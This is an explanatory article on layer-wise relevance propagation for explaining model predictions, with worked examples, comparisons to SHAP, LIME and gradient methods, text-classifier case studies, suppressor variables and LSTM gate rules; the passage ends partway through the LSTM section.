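# Relevance-based explanations beyond convolutional networks: text classifiers, LSTMs, one-class SVMs and clustering

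## How relevance propagation works and what it assumes about a model

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. The model takes a list of numbers, called input features, which may represent the pixels of an image or the words of a document. It uses them to compute an output score, such as the strength of the evidence that an image shows a cat. LRP divides that score among the input features. Each feature's share, called its relevance score, is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The shares should add up to the output score.

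LRP therefore shows how much each feature contributed to one output for one input. This can reveal that a model relies on features irrelevant to its task. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes two image classifiers that recognised horses about equally well in tests but used different parts of the images. For the neural network, the relevance fell on the outline of the horse. For the Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model, it fell mostly on a copyright tag that appeared in many of the horse photographs.

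### Origins

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for two families of image classifier, bag-of-visual-words classifiers and neural networks. The paper begins with the bag-of-visual-words classifier, which describes many small patches of an image and records in a histogram how strongly they match a fixed vocabulary of "visual words". A support vector machine then scores the histogram by its similarity to stored training examples, as measured by a function called a kernel. LRP became known through its use on convolutional networks, which are neural networks that pass an image through stacked layers of small local filters.

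Bach and colleagues worked backwards through these steps. They split the classifier's score among the entries of the histogram, then split each entry's share among the patches in proportion to their contributions to that entry, and finally spread each patch's share evenly over the pixels it covered. On photographs from a standard competition data set, faces and hands came out as evidence for "person", and blue sky seemed to count towards "aeroplane". The training data did not include the locations of the people and aeroplanes in the pictures.

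Other uses followed quickly. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) already mentions work on text documents and recordings of brain activity. Fraunhofer HHI, which helped develop the method, lists later extensions on its web page *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. These cover recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step; one-class support vector machines, which score how anomalous a data point is; and k-means clustering, which sorts unlabelled points into groups.

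### Relevance scores, messages and conservation

LRP treats a model as a stack of layers, each consisting of units that compute one number apiece. Let $j$ stand for a unit in one layer and $k$ for a unit in the layer above. Unit $k$ takes the activations $a_j$ from below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{jk}$, adds a constant $b_k$ (the bias), and applies a function $g$ to the total:

$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = g(z_k).$$

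A common choice for $g$ is the rectifier, $\max(0, z_k)$, which replaces negative totals with zero. Units that use it are called ReLUs.

An explanation starts with an ordinary forward pass, which fixes all the activations and the output score $f(x)$. The output unit receives that whole score as its relevance. In the backward pass, every unit $k$ then splits its relevance $R_k$ into messages $R_{j \leftarrow k}$, one for each unit $j$ that fed it, and every unit $j$ adds up the messages that reach it:

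$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}.$$

If both equations hold everywhere, the relevance in each layer sums to the same total, and the scores of the input features sum to $f(x)$. This property is called conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare it to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

A classifier with several classes has several output scores, and the backward pass can start from any of them. In *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017), Leila Arras and colleagues describe LRP as giving each input variable one signed value per class. In Bach and colleagues' digit experiments, the blank space at the top of a handwritten 4 counted for the class "4" and against the class "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there.

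Conservation alone guarantees very little. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out that the sum would still be right if every pixel got an equal share of the score, or if the first pixel got all of it. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints and left the choice of algorithm to the user. The propagation rule, which is the formula for the messages, makes an explanation informative.

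### The basic rules

The simplest rule sends relevance back in proportion to what each unit contributed on the way forward:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k.$$

The numerator is the amount that unit $j$ added to the total of unit $k$, and the denominator is that total. Later papers call this proportional rule LRP-0. The rule does not include the function $g$, so relevance passes through the non-linearity unchanged. A nonzero bias absorbs the fraction $b_k / z_k$ of unit $k$'s relevance, so conservation holds only approximately.

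An input of zero always gets a relevance score of zero under this rule, so it matters how the data is encoded. Bach and colleagues rescaled their digit images to give blank pixels the value −1 instead of 0, so that the network could use both blank areas and ink as evidence.

The proportional rule misbehaves when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 100 and −99 to a unit with a relevance of 1. The total is 1, so the messages are 100 and −99, which conserve relevance perfectly and are out of all proportion to the score. The epsilon rule (LRP-ε) damps such cases by adding a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

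$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k,$$

where $\operatorname{sign}(z_k)$ is 1 for totals of zero or more and −1 otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the messages in the example shrink to 50 and −49.5. The price is some conservation, since the stabiliser absorbs part of the relevance, and a very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs nearly all of it.

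A third option keeps only the positive contributions. Write $w_{jk}^+$ for the weight if it is positive and zero if it is not. For activations that are never negative, as after a rectifier, the positive contributions to unit $k$ add up to $z_k^+ = \sum_j a_j w_{jk}^+$, and each unit $j$ receives relevance in proportion to its part of that total:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k \cdot \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{z_k^+}.$$

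The rule conserves relevance and, for a positive output, produces no negative scores. It has several names in the literature: the $z^+$ rule, or LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$ because it is a special case of the alpha-beta rule, which weights positive contributions by $\alpha$ and negative ones by $-\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. (The 2015 paper wrote the constraint as $\alpha + \beta = 1$ and let $\beta$ be negative, so the same setting can appear with either sign.) The gamma rule (LRP-γ) covers the ground in between by replacing $w_{jk}$ with $w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+$. At $\gamma = 0$ it is the proportional rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the positive-only one.

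Practitioners often mix rules within one network. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule near the output of an image network and rules that favour positive contributions in the convolutional layers below. They note that other architectures may need a different configuration, and that the epsilon rule worked well for one convolutional text classifier.

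### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, two ReLU units, and no biases:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 3x_1 - 2x_2) = 4, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad f = 2h_1 - h_2 = 5.$$

The output unit starts with a relevance of 5. Unit $h_1$ contributed $2 \cdot 4 = 8$ to the output and unit $h_2$ contributed $-3$. The proportional rule gives $h_1$ the relevance $\tfrac{8}{5} \cdot 5 = 8$ and $h_2$ the relevance $\tfrac{-3}{5} \cdot 5 = -3$, for a total of 5.

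One layer down, the total of 4 in $h_1$ came from $3x_1 = 6$ and $-2x_2 = -2$. Its relevance of 8 therefore splits into $\tfrac{6}{4} \cdot 8 = 12$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac{-2}{4} \cdot 8 = -4$ for $x_2$. The total of 3 in $h_2$ came from 2 and 1, so its relevance of −3 splits into −2 and −1. Adding up the messages:

$$R_1 = 12 - 2 = 10, \qquad R_2 = -4 - 1 = -5, \qquad R_1 + R_2 = 5 = f(x).$$

The first input raised the score by twice its final value, and the second lowered it by half that amount. In the same network, the positive-only rule assigns all 5 units of relevance to $h_1$, the only hidden unit with a positive effect on the output, and from there to $x_1$, the only input with a positive effect on $h_1$. The input scores are therefore 5 and 0. They also add up to the output, but they don't show the second input's negative contribution.

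### Deriving a rule from a reference point

In 2015 the rules were still heuristics. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed at the end of that year, derives some of them from a first-order Taylor expansion, the approximation of a function by its value and slopes at a nearby reference point $\tilde{x}$:

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x}).$$

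If the function is zero at the reference point, the terms of the sum divide the score among the features, one term per feature. This works badly when applied to a deep network in a single step. A suitable reference point is hard to find, and a search may find one that looks identical to the original image but has a completely different score. The slopes of a deep network are also very noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids these problems by expanding each unit separately.

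For one ReLU unit the calculation is short. Write its relevance as $R_k = a_k c_k$ and treat $c_k$ as a constant. On the side where the unit is active it is a linear function of its inputs, so the expansion has no higher-order terms, and the message to input $j$ is

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = (a_j - \tilde{a}_j)\, w_{jk}\, c_k.$$

Only the reference point $\tilde{a}$ remains open. In the worked example, $h_1$ has an activation of 4 and a relevance of 8, so $c = 2$. Its inputs are $(2, 1)$ and its weights $(3, -2)$. Three choices of a point at which the unit falls to zero lead to three different rules:

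| How to reach the reference point | Reference point | Message to $x_1$ | Message to $x_2$ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink both inputs together | (0, 0) | 12 | −4 | proportional |
| Shrink only inputs with a positive weight | (0.67, 1) | 8 | 0 | positive-only |
| Go to the nearest point where the unit is zero | (1.08, 1.62) | 5.54 | 2.46 | squared weights ($w^2$ rule) |

Every row adds up to 8, but the relevance of $x_2$ goes from negative through zero to positive. The actual value of $x_2$ is 1, which lowers the unit's output compared with an input of 0. It raises the output compared with an input of 1.62, because the weight is negative and 1 is the smaller value. A relevance score therefore always depends on a comparison with another input value, even when the rule's formula doesn't show it.

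Samek and colleagues use this view to argue that in deep networks the proportional rule can bring irrelevant factors into the explanation, because its reference point is the origin, which is often far from the data. The derivation itself also has a weakness, since in lower layers $c_k$ depends on the activations. Montavon and colleagues call it only approximately constant, arguing that the dependence is indirect and diluted by two nested sums.

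### Other ways of scoring features

Later sections compare LRP with six other methods.

- **Sensitivity analysis** scores a feature by the squared slope of the output, $(\partial f / \partial x_i)^2$. It measures how strongly a small change in the feature would alter the output.
- **Gradient × input** multiplies the slope by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$.
- **Integrated gradients** averages the slope along a straight path from a reference point to the input and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled, $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$.
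- **Occlusion** sets a feature to zero, or covers a patch of an image, and records how far the output falls.
- **SHAP** approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory. To obtain a Shapley value, one adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in output when feature $i$ joins.
- **LIME** samples points around the input, fits a linear model to the outputs there, and reads the scores off that simpler model.

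For a linear model without a bias, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, most of these differences disappear. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) show in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that occlusion, Shapley values, integrated gradients and the proportional rule all return $w_i x_i$ when zero stands for an absent feature. Gradient × input also returns $w_i x_i$. Sensitivity analysis returns $w_i^2$, which does not depend on the input.

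Two rectifiers are enough to make the methods' scores differ. These are the scores for the worked example, with zero as the reference value for methods that need one. LIME has no row because its scores depend on the sample.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, proportional rule | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| LRP, epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ | 6.75 | −3.29 | 3.46 |
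| LRP, positive-only rule | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient × input | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Sensitivity analysis cannot distinguish the two inputs, although one supports the output and the other opposes it. Montavon and colleagues explain that, for a car detector, squared slopes show what would make an image more or less a car, whereas a decomposition of the score shows what makes it a car. Samek and colleagues (2016) discuss a photograph of a scooter in which sensitivity analysis marked stretches of empty street, where adding something like a motorbike would have changed the score.

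The scores for $x_1$ differ because of the rectifier in $h_1$. Setting $x_1$ to zero makes $h_1$ zero instead of negative, so the output falls by only 6, not the 10 expected from the slope at the original input. If $x_2$ is already absent, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by the full 10. The Shapley value of 8 is the average of the two cases.

The proportional rule, gradient × input and integrated gradients coincide here, as they do on all ReLU networks without biases. Samek and colleagues prove in the 2020 review that applying the proportional rule at every layer of such a network is equivalent to gradient × input. Integrated gradients from zero gives the same scores. LRP offers something different only where the user picks other rules or the model contains operations other than weighted sums and rectifiers.

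LRP is also fast. In the same review, it produced 204 explanations per second on VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion.

### The feature-removal test

There is no list of correct relevance scores to check an explanation against, because compiling one would require already knowing how the model computes its output. The usual substitute is the feature-removal test, which removes features one at a time, from the highest relevance score to the lowest, and records the model's output after each removal. A steep fall in the output, or equivalently a small area under the curve of recorded outputs, indicates that the method found features the model was using. In the worked network, removing $x_1$ first lowers the output from 5 to −1, while removing $x_2$ first raises it to 10. Sensitivity analysis gives the two features equal scores, so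 it provides no reason to remove $x_1$ first.

Bach and colleagues devised the test for images, where it is called pixel-flipping. When they inverted the pixels of handwritten digits, starting with the most relevant, the score of the correct digit dropped fast, but it dropped slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was close to zero. Inverting the most relevant pixels of a 3 made the network classify it as an 8. The equivalent for text is to set a word's vector to zero.

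A steep early drop in this test can mean that an explanation has found the evidence, or only that it has found an effective way to disrupt the model's output. In the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues, integrated gradients produced by far the steepest initial fall in score on two image networks, but the fall then stalled. After a tenth of the pixels were removed, a picture of a Swiss mountain dog had lost most of its score but looked almost untouched. The method had picked out the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, without finding the whole pattern that identifies the dog.

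Results also depend on what replaces the missing feature. Montavon and colleagues advise keeping the altered input as close as possible to realistic data, because a network may behave erratically on unrealistic inputs. Occlusion has an advantage when it uses the same replacement value as the test, because the first step of the test then measures exactly what occlusion measures.

### What a model must supply

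LRP starts from a single number, which must be the quantity someone wants explained. Choosing it takes some thought even for an ordinary classifier. Samek and colleagues explain the class "passenger car" for an image that also contains a locomotive. If LRP starts from the raw class score, both vehicles receive positive relevance. If it starts from the log-odds of the class against all other classes, the locomotive receives negative relevance because it is evidence for a competing class.

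The model must also have layers, or be convertible into a layered form, and every operation between layers needs a rule. The rules above cover any unit that sums separate contributions from its inputs and then applies a function to the total. They extend to units that take a maximum, for instance by passing all the relevance to the largest input.

A linear text classifier meets all of these conditions because it has a class score and a single layer, and its only operation is a weighted sum. An LSTM, a recurrent network with an internal memory, has a suitable output and a layered structure, but it multiplies signals together, and a product is not a sum of separate contributions. Many anomaly detectors and clustering models have no layers, and their output, such as a cluster number, is not yet a score that can be divided among the features.

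## Linear text classifiers: one relevance score per word

A linear text classifier sorts documents into categories by computing a score for each category as a sum over the document's words. Each word adds its fixed weight for that category, multiplied by a number that reflects how prominent the word is in the document. The terms of this sum already divide the score among the words, so LRP takes a single step and needs a rule only for the bias, which belongs to no word.

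### From words to a score

A bag-of-words representation describes a document as a list of numbers, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary, and ignores word order. The simplest choice is to count how often each word occurs. TFIDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) multiplies the count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. In *What is relevant in a text document?*, the value for word $i$ is

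$$\text{count}_i \cdot \left(1 + \log \frac{1+N}{1+n_i}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of training documents and $n_i$ is the number of them that contain the word. The factor is 1 for a word that appears in every training document. With the study's 11,314 training documents and natural logarithms, it is about 8 for a word that appears in only nine. The researchers then rescaled each document's values so that their squares add up to 1, which prevents long documents from having larger values than short ones.

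A linear support vector machine (SVM) turns the rescaled values $x_i$ into one score per category:

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

Training sets the weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$ so that the boundary $s = 0$ separates the category's documents from all others with as wide a margin as possible.

### Dividing the score among the words

For each word in the document, the relevance score is

$$R_i = w_i x_i + \frac{b}{D},$$

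where $D$ is the number of non-zero features, which is the number of different vocabulary words in the document. The bias is split equally among those words, so the scores add up exactly to $s$. A word that does not occur gets zero, although in some kernel models, which a later section covers, absent words can receive relevance too.

In this invented example, a classifier for posts about space flight has a bias of −0.4. The document contains four words from the classifier's vocabulary but not a fifth, "shuttle".

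| Word | Value $x_i$ | Weight $w_i$ | $w_i x_i$ | Relevance score | Sensitivity $w_i^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orbit | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 4.00 |
| launch | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| patient | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.70 | −0.80 | 1.96 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| shuttle (absent) | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |

The relevance scores add up to 0.95, the classifier's score for the document. "Orbit" raised it most, and "patient" lowered it. The word "the" has a small positive weight, but its share of the bias makes its relevance score negative. Every word present gets the same share, so the bias never changes the words' ranking, but it can change the sign of a word's relevance score when the word's own contribution is small.

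Sensitivity analysis, whose scores do not depend on the document, ranks "shuttle" first and "patient" above "launch". Samek and colleagues (2016) argue that a feature should count as relevant only if it is present and the classifier is sensitive to it. The product $w_i x_i$ reflects both conditions.

Researchers had already applied LRP in a similar way in image classification, where bag-of-visual-words and Fisher vector classifiers also feed a list of features to an SVM.

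### What the word scores exposed

Arras and colleagues tried the method on 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of posts to twenty internet discussion groups. It has 11,314 training documents and 7,532 test documents from a different period. They trained a linear SVM with a vocabulary of 70,631 words and three convolutional networks, which read one, two or three consecutive words at a time. The networks represented each word as a word2vec vector, a list of 300 numbers that an earlier model had learned from unlabelled text. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors. LRP gives each of the 300 numbers a relevance score, and the word's score is their sum.

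The SVM classified 80.10% of the test documents correctly, and the best network, which processed two words at a time, 80.19%. Both kinds of model are now dated, but the comparison is still useful because the two classifiers used the words quite differently despite their almost equal accuracy.

For one post about space flight, the network's relevance was concentrated on a few words clearly related to the topic, while the SVM's was more spread out. In the SVM's score for the medicine group, function words such as "the", "is" and "of" had large relevance scores, some positive and some negative, while "sickness", "mental" and "distress" counted against medicine. This is partly because the TFIDF formula's factor never falls below 1, so the formula never reduces the weight of very common words to zero.

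The researchers also listed the twenty words with the highest relevance scores for a category anywhere in the test set. The SVM's list for medicine included "she", because one post used the word 18 times. Its list for space flight included "pat", "henry" and "nicho". In the training data, 79.1% of the 201 occurrences of "henry" and 54.1% of those of "pat" came from the space group. "Nicho" appeared only in nine space posts, which also gave it a high TFIDF value. The researchers had removed the headers of the posts, but names in the text still identified the group. A classifier that relies on them may do well on posts from the same community but badly on other texts about space flight.

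These lists may reflect a worse SVM rather than worse explanations of it. Arras and colleagues take them as evidence that the network gives better explanations, but if the SVM did use "henry" as evidence for space flight, then a high relevance score for "henry" is correct, and someone checking the model would want to find it.

"Weightlessness" appeared in the space post but in none of the training documents, so the SVM had no feature or weight for it and could not assign it any relevance. The network could use it because the word2vec vector for "weightlessness" resembled those of words in the training data. Some of the highest-scoring words on the network's lists were missing from the training data.

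### The explanatory power index

To compare the two models with a number, Arras and colleagues built a document summary vector from the relevance scores of each document. For the SVM, this is simply the list of relevance scores, with zeros for absent words. For a network, it is a sum of the word2vec vectors $x_t$ of the words in the document, each weighted by relevance. The weighting can use one score per word or, in the more successful element-wise version, a separate score for each of the 300 numbers:

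$$d_i = \sum_t R_{i,t}\, x_{i,t},$$

where $t$ runs over the positions in the document and $i$ over the 300 numbers.

The explanatory power index measures how well these vectors group documents by topic. It takes five steps to calculate:

1. Compute a summary vector for every test document, using the relevance scores for the category that the model predicted.
2. Rescale each vector to length 1.
3. Split the vectors at random into two halves, and classify each vector in one half by a vote among its $K$ nearest neighbours in the other half.
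4. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the accuracy for each value of $K$.
5. Report the highest average accuracy over all values of $K$.

The table gives the results for the SVM and for the best network, with element-wise weighting for the network's LRP and sensitivity analysis. The last two rows are baselines that use no explanation.

| Weighting of the words | Network (word2vec vectors) | SVM (bag of words) |
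|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.8076 | 0.7978 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.7993 | 0.7837 |
| TFIDF | 0.6816 | 0.7592 |
| Equal weights | 0.6208 | 0.6669 |

LRP beat the TFIDF baseline for both models at the 0.05 significance level. The network's lead over the SVM was less than one percentage point and significant only at the 0.10 level, which is weak evidence that one model is more explainable than the other. The network's vectors had 300 numbers, compared with 70,631 for the SVM.

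Another problem with the index is that the summary vectors contain information about the model's prediction, because the relevance scores depend on the predicted category. If the SVM assigns two documents to space flight, the same list of space-flight weights applies to the words in both, which tends to make the documents neighbours. The neighbour vote can then partly recover the classifier's own answers. Consistent with this, the index values are close to the two models' test accuracies of 80.19% and 80.10%, and the SVM's sensitivity analysis vectors beat TFIDF even though they only record which words are present and which category the model predicted.

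A high index therefore shows that relevance-weighted vectors preserve a document's topic, but not that the scores describe the model's computation correctly or would help a person understand the model. Word scores may be more useful where no category labels exist, for example to explain why an algorithm put a document in a particular cluster.

### Deleting words

Arras and colleagues also ran feature-removal tests, but only on the three networks. They used the 4,963 test documents with at least 100 words and deleted up to 50 words from each by setting their word2vec vectors to zero. They did this in three ways:

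- In documents that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the words with the highest relevance for the true category first. Accuracy should fall.
- In misclassified documents, they deleted the words with the lowest relevance for the true category first, which are the words that count most strongly against it. Accuracy should rise.
- In misclassified documents, they deleted the words with the highest relevance for the wrongly predicted category first. Accuracy should rise here too.

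In all three tests, LRP produced a larger change in the expected direction than sensitivity analysis or random deletion. The difference was clearest in the test that deleted words counting against the true category. Sensitivity scores are never negative, so the lowest ones belong to words that hardly affect the output, and deleting these words changed accuracy even less than deleting words at random.

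The two methods often ranked the same word first. In a sample of 1,165 documents, their top word was the same 81.9% of the time for the best network, but their top four words were the same only 4.0% of the time. For the SVM, the figures were 50.9% and 1.6%.

The researchers left the SVM out of the deletion tests because removing a word from a bag of words is not comparable to zeroing a vector in a network. The test would also show little about LRP on a linear model. If deleting a word leaves the other values unchanged, LRP ranks the words in the same order as occlusion, so it is guaranteed to pass. In the invented example, deleting "orbit" lowers the score from 0.95 to −0.45, more than any other single deletion does.

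### Suppressor variables

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed why a linear model needs explaining even though anyone can read its weights. Brain researchers train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors and often take a large weight as a sign that the sensor picks up the brain activity of interest. For a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, only the classifier's accuracy matters. But a surgeon who relied on the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

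Their simplest example has two sensors. One records a signal $s$ mixed with noise $d$, such as a heartbeat, and the other records only the noise:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s.$$

The classifier recovers the signal perfectly. Its two weights, 1 and −1, are equal in magnitude, although $x_2$ contains no information about the signal. A feature like $x_2$ is called a suppressor variable because it is statistically unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

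With numbers, the relevance scores look odd:

| Signal | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

When the signal is 1 and the noise is −3, the only informative feature appears to be evidence against the correct answer, and the uninformative feature appears to provide all the evidence for it. If the noise changes to 3, both scores change sign while the output stays the same.

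A suppressor can even get the largest weight. In a second example from the same paper, one sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label and the other has a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one, which raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the label to 0.92.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, traced the problem in LRP to the noise in the input. When the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the signal contributes 1 through $x_1$ and 0 through $x_2$, while the noise contributes 3 and −3. The noise cancels when the model adds these contributions, but LRP reports them separately, so the noise remains.

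Their remedy, PatternAttribution, uses the training data to estimate which part of the input varies with the output, then treats the rest as noise and uses it as the reference point. In the example, the reference point becomes (3, 3), where the output is zero. The relevance scores are then $1 \cdot (4 - 3) = 1$ for $x_1$ and $-1 \cdot (3 - 3) = 0$ for the suppressor, $x_2$. For linear models, the 2013 paper had already proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which is also zero for $x_2$.

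In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022) tested a range of explanation methods on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. They placed the signal in the two left corners and a strong source of noise in the two upper corners, so the upper right corner contained noise but no signal. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such data sets. LRP, SHAP and LIME assigned importance to the upper right corner, even when the classifier was almost perfect. PatternAttribution and the covariance method largely avoided it.

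It is unclear how often this happens in text. The function words with large scores in the newsgroup SVM could be suppressors, but they could also reflect overfitting or real differences in writing style between the groups. Relevance scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

One reply is that relevance scores are supposed to describe the model, not the world, and the model does use the suppressor. If the second sensor fails and reads 0 when the signal is −1 and the noise is 3, the output changes from −1 to 2 and the classifier gives the wrong answer. Anyone who maintains the system needs to know that it depends on that sensor.

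*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) defends a version of this reply for Shapley values. It compares two ways of handling correlated features in linear models and finds that they suit different purposes. Interventional Shapley values, which are computed by changing one feature without regard to the others, are better for finding changes that alter a model's prediction. Observational ones, which account for the correlations, recovered more of the true features from a sparse model in a biological data set. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) judges explanations only by whether they identify what influenced the model, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation.

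Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (revised April 2026), agree that most methods try to identify the features a model uses. But they argue that this is not enough for purposes such as checking a model for bias or making scientific discoveries. A hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex may be discriminating, or it may be correcting another feature for differences between the sexes. A medical model may use a patient's age only to correct blood pressure for its normal rise with age, even though age itself is unrelated to the disease.

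They also question what it means for a model to use a feature. In the two-sensor example, changing the recorded value of $x_2$ from 3 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 4. But if the heartbeat stops interfering, both sensors change together and the output remains 1. The output therefore depends on the input $x_2$ but not on the heartbeat it measures.

The feature-removal test does not settle the dispute, because removing a feature is the same kind of change as the sensor failure. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) calculated that removing the suppressor from a two-feature classifier increases the classifier's error. An explanation that gives the suppressor a high score will therefore pass the test.

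The critics propose instead that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. "Henry" would meet this criterion because the name was more common in the space group, but few people would accept it as a good reason for the classification. Wilming and colleagues (2022) also acknowledge that in non-linear problems, features may be informative only in combination.

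The reply seems right, but only about how the classifier arrived at its score. The values 4 and −3 correctly explain that for the two sensors, but they are misleading about which sensor detects the signal, which cannot be determined from the model's weights alone.

Most recent work tries to include information about the data in the explanation. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the covariance idea to single predictions of non-linear models. The method fits a linear approximation around the input, as LIME does, and then converts its weights. On a benchmark of artificial images, it gave less credit to suppressors than other methods did. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring a feature's importance requires knowing the causal relations between the features and the target.

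The dispute also affects one of the main uses of relevance scores, catching models that rely on artefacts. A high score for a watermark in an image could mean that the model uses the watermark as a shortcut to the answer, or that it is subtracting the watermark's effect on the other pixels. According to *Feature salience* (2026), methods that only assign scores to features cannot distinguish these two cases.

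## Recurrent networks: passing relevance through the gates of an LSTM

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. To classify a film review, it combines the first word with an initial state, then combines each later word with the state from the previous step. A linear layer turns the final state into class scores. Written out step by step, the recurrent network is a deep network with one layer per word, so LRP can run backwards through it from the score to the first word.

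Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM (long short-term memory) in 1997, and it was for years the standard recurrent network for text and speech. Attention-based models (covered in the next section) have since replaced it in most language work. An LSTM adds information to a memory instead of recomputing its whole state at every step, so it can use words from much earlier in the sequence. It controls what enters and leaves the memory through multiplications, which the basic LRP rules do not handle.

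### The equations

At step $t$ the LSTM receives an input $x_t$, such as a word vector, and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$. It computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_t &= \tanh(W_s x_t + U_s h_{t-1} + b_s) && \text{signal} \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate} \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate} \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate} \\
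c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot s_t && \text{cell state} \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{output}
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. The signal is the new content that could enter the cell state. The input gate sets how much of it enters, the forget gate sets how much of the old cell state remains, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state the rest of the network receives.

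### Why products need their own rule

Much of an LSTM's computation fits the rules for ordinary layers. The inputs to $\tanh$ and $\sigma$ are weighted sums, and the new cell state is the sum of the retained part of the old state and the newly added information. The epsilon rule can divide relevance among the terms of both kinds of sum.

But the two terms of the cell state are products, and so is the output. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.8, the result is 0.4. It would be zero if either factor were zero, so neither contributes a separate amount. Gradient × input multiplies each factor by the product's derivative with respect to that factor. This assigns the full 0.4 to each, so the shares add up to twice the product and relevance is not conserved.

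This mistake has affected published results. Marco Ancona and colleagues tested LRP on an LSTM in 2017 and found that it did worse than simpler methods. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues consider that comparison inconclusive because Ancona's team used ordinary gradients at the products.

### The signal takes all

The rule that most later work uses comes from Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. Where a gate $g$ multiplies a signal $s$ and the product has relevance $R_p$, they set

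$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_p.$$

When a gate multiplies a signal, all of the product's relevance goes to the signal and none to the gate. Later papers call this rule signal-take-all, or LRP-all. In the product $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, the old cell state $c_{t-1}$ is the signal. The rule also works for the GRU, a related recurrent network with fewer gates.

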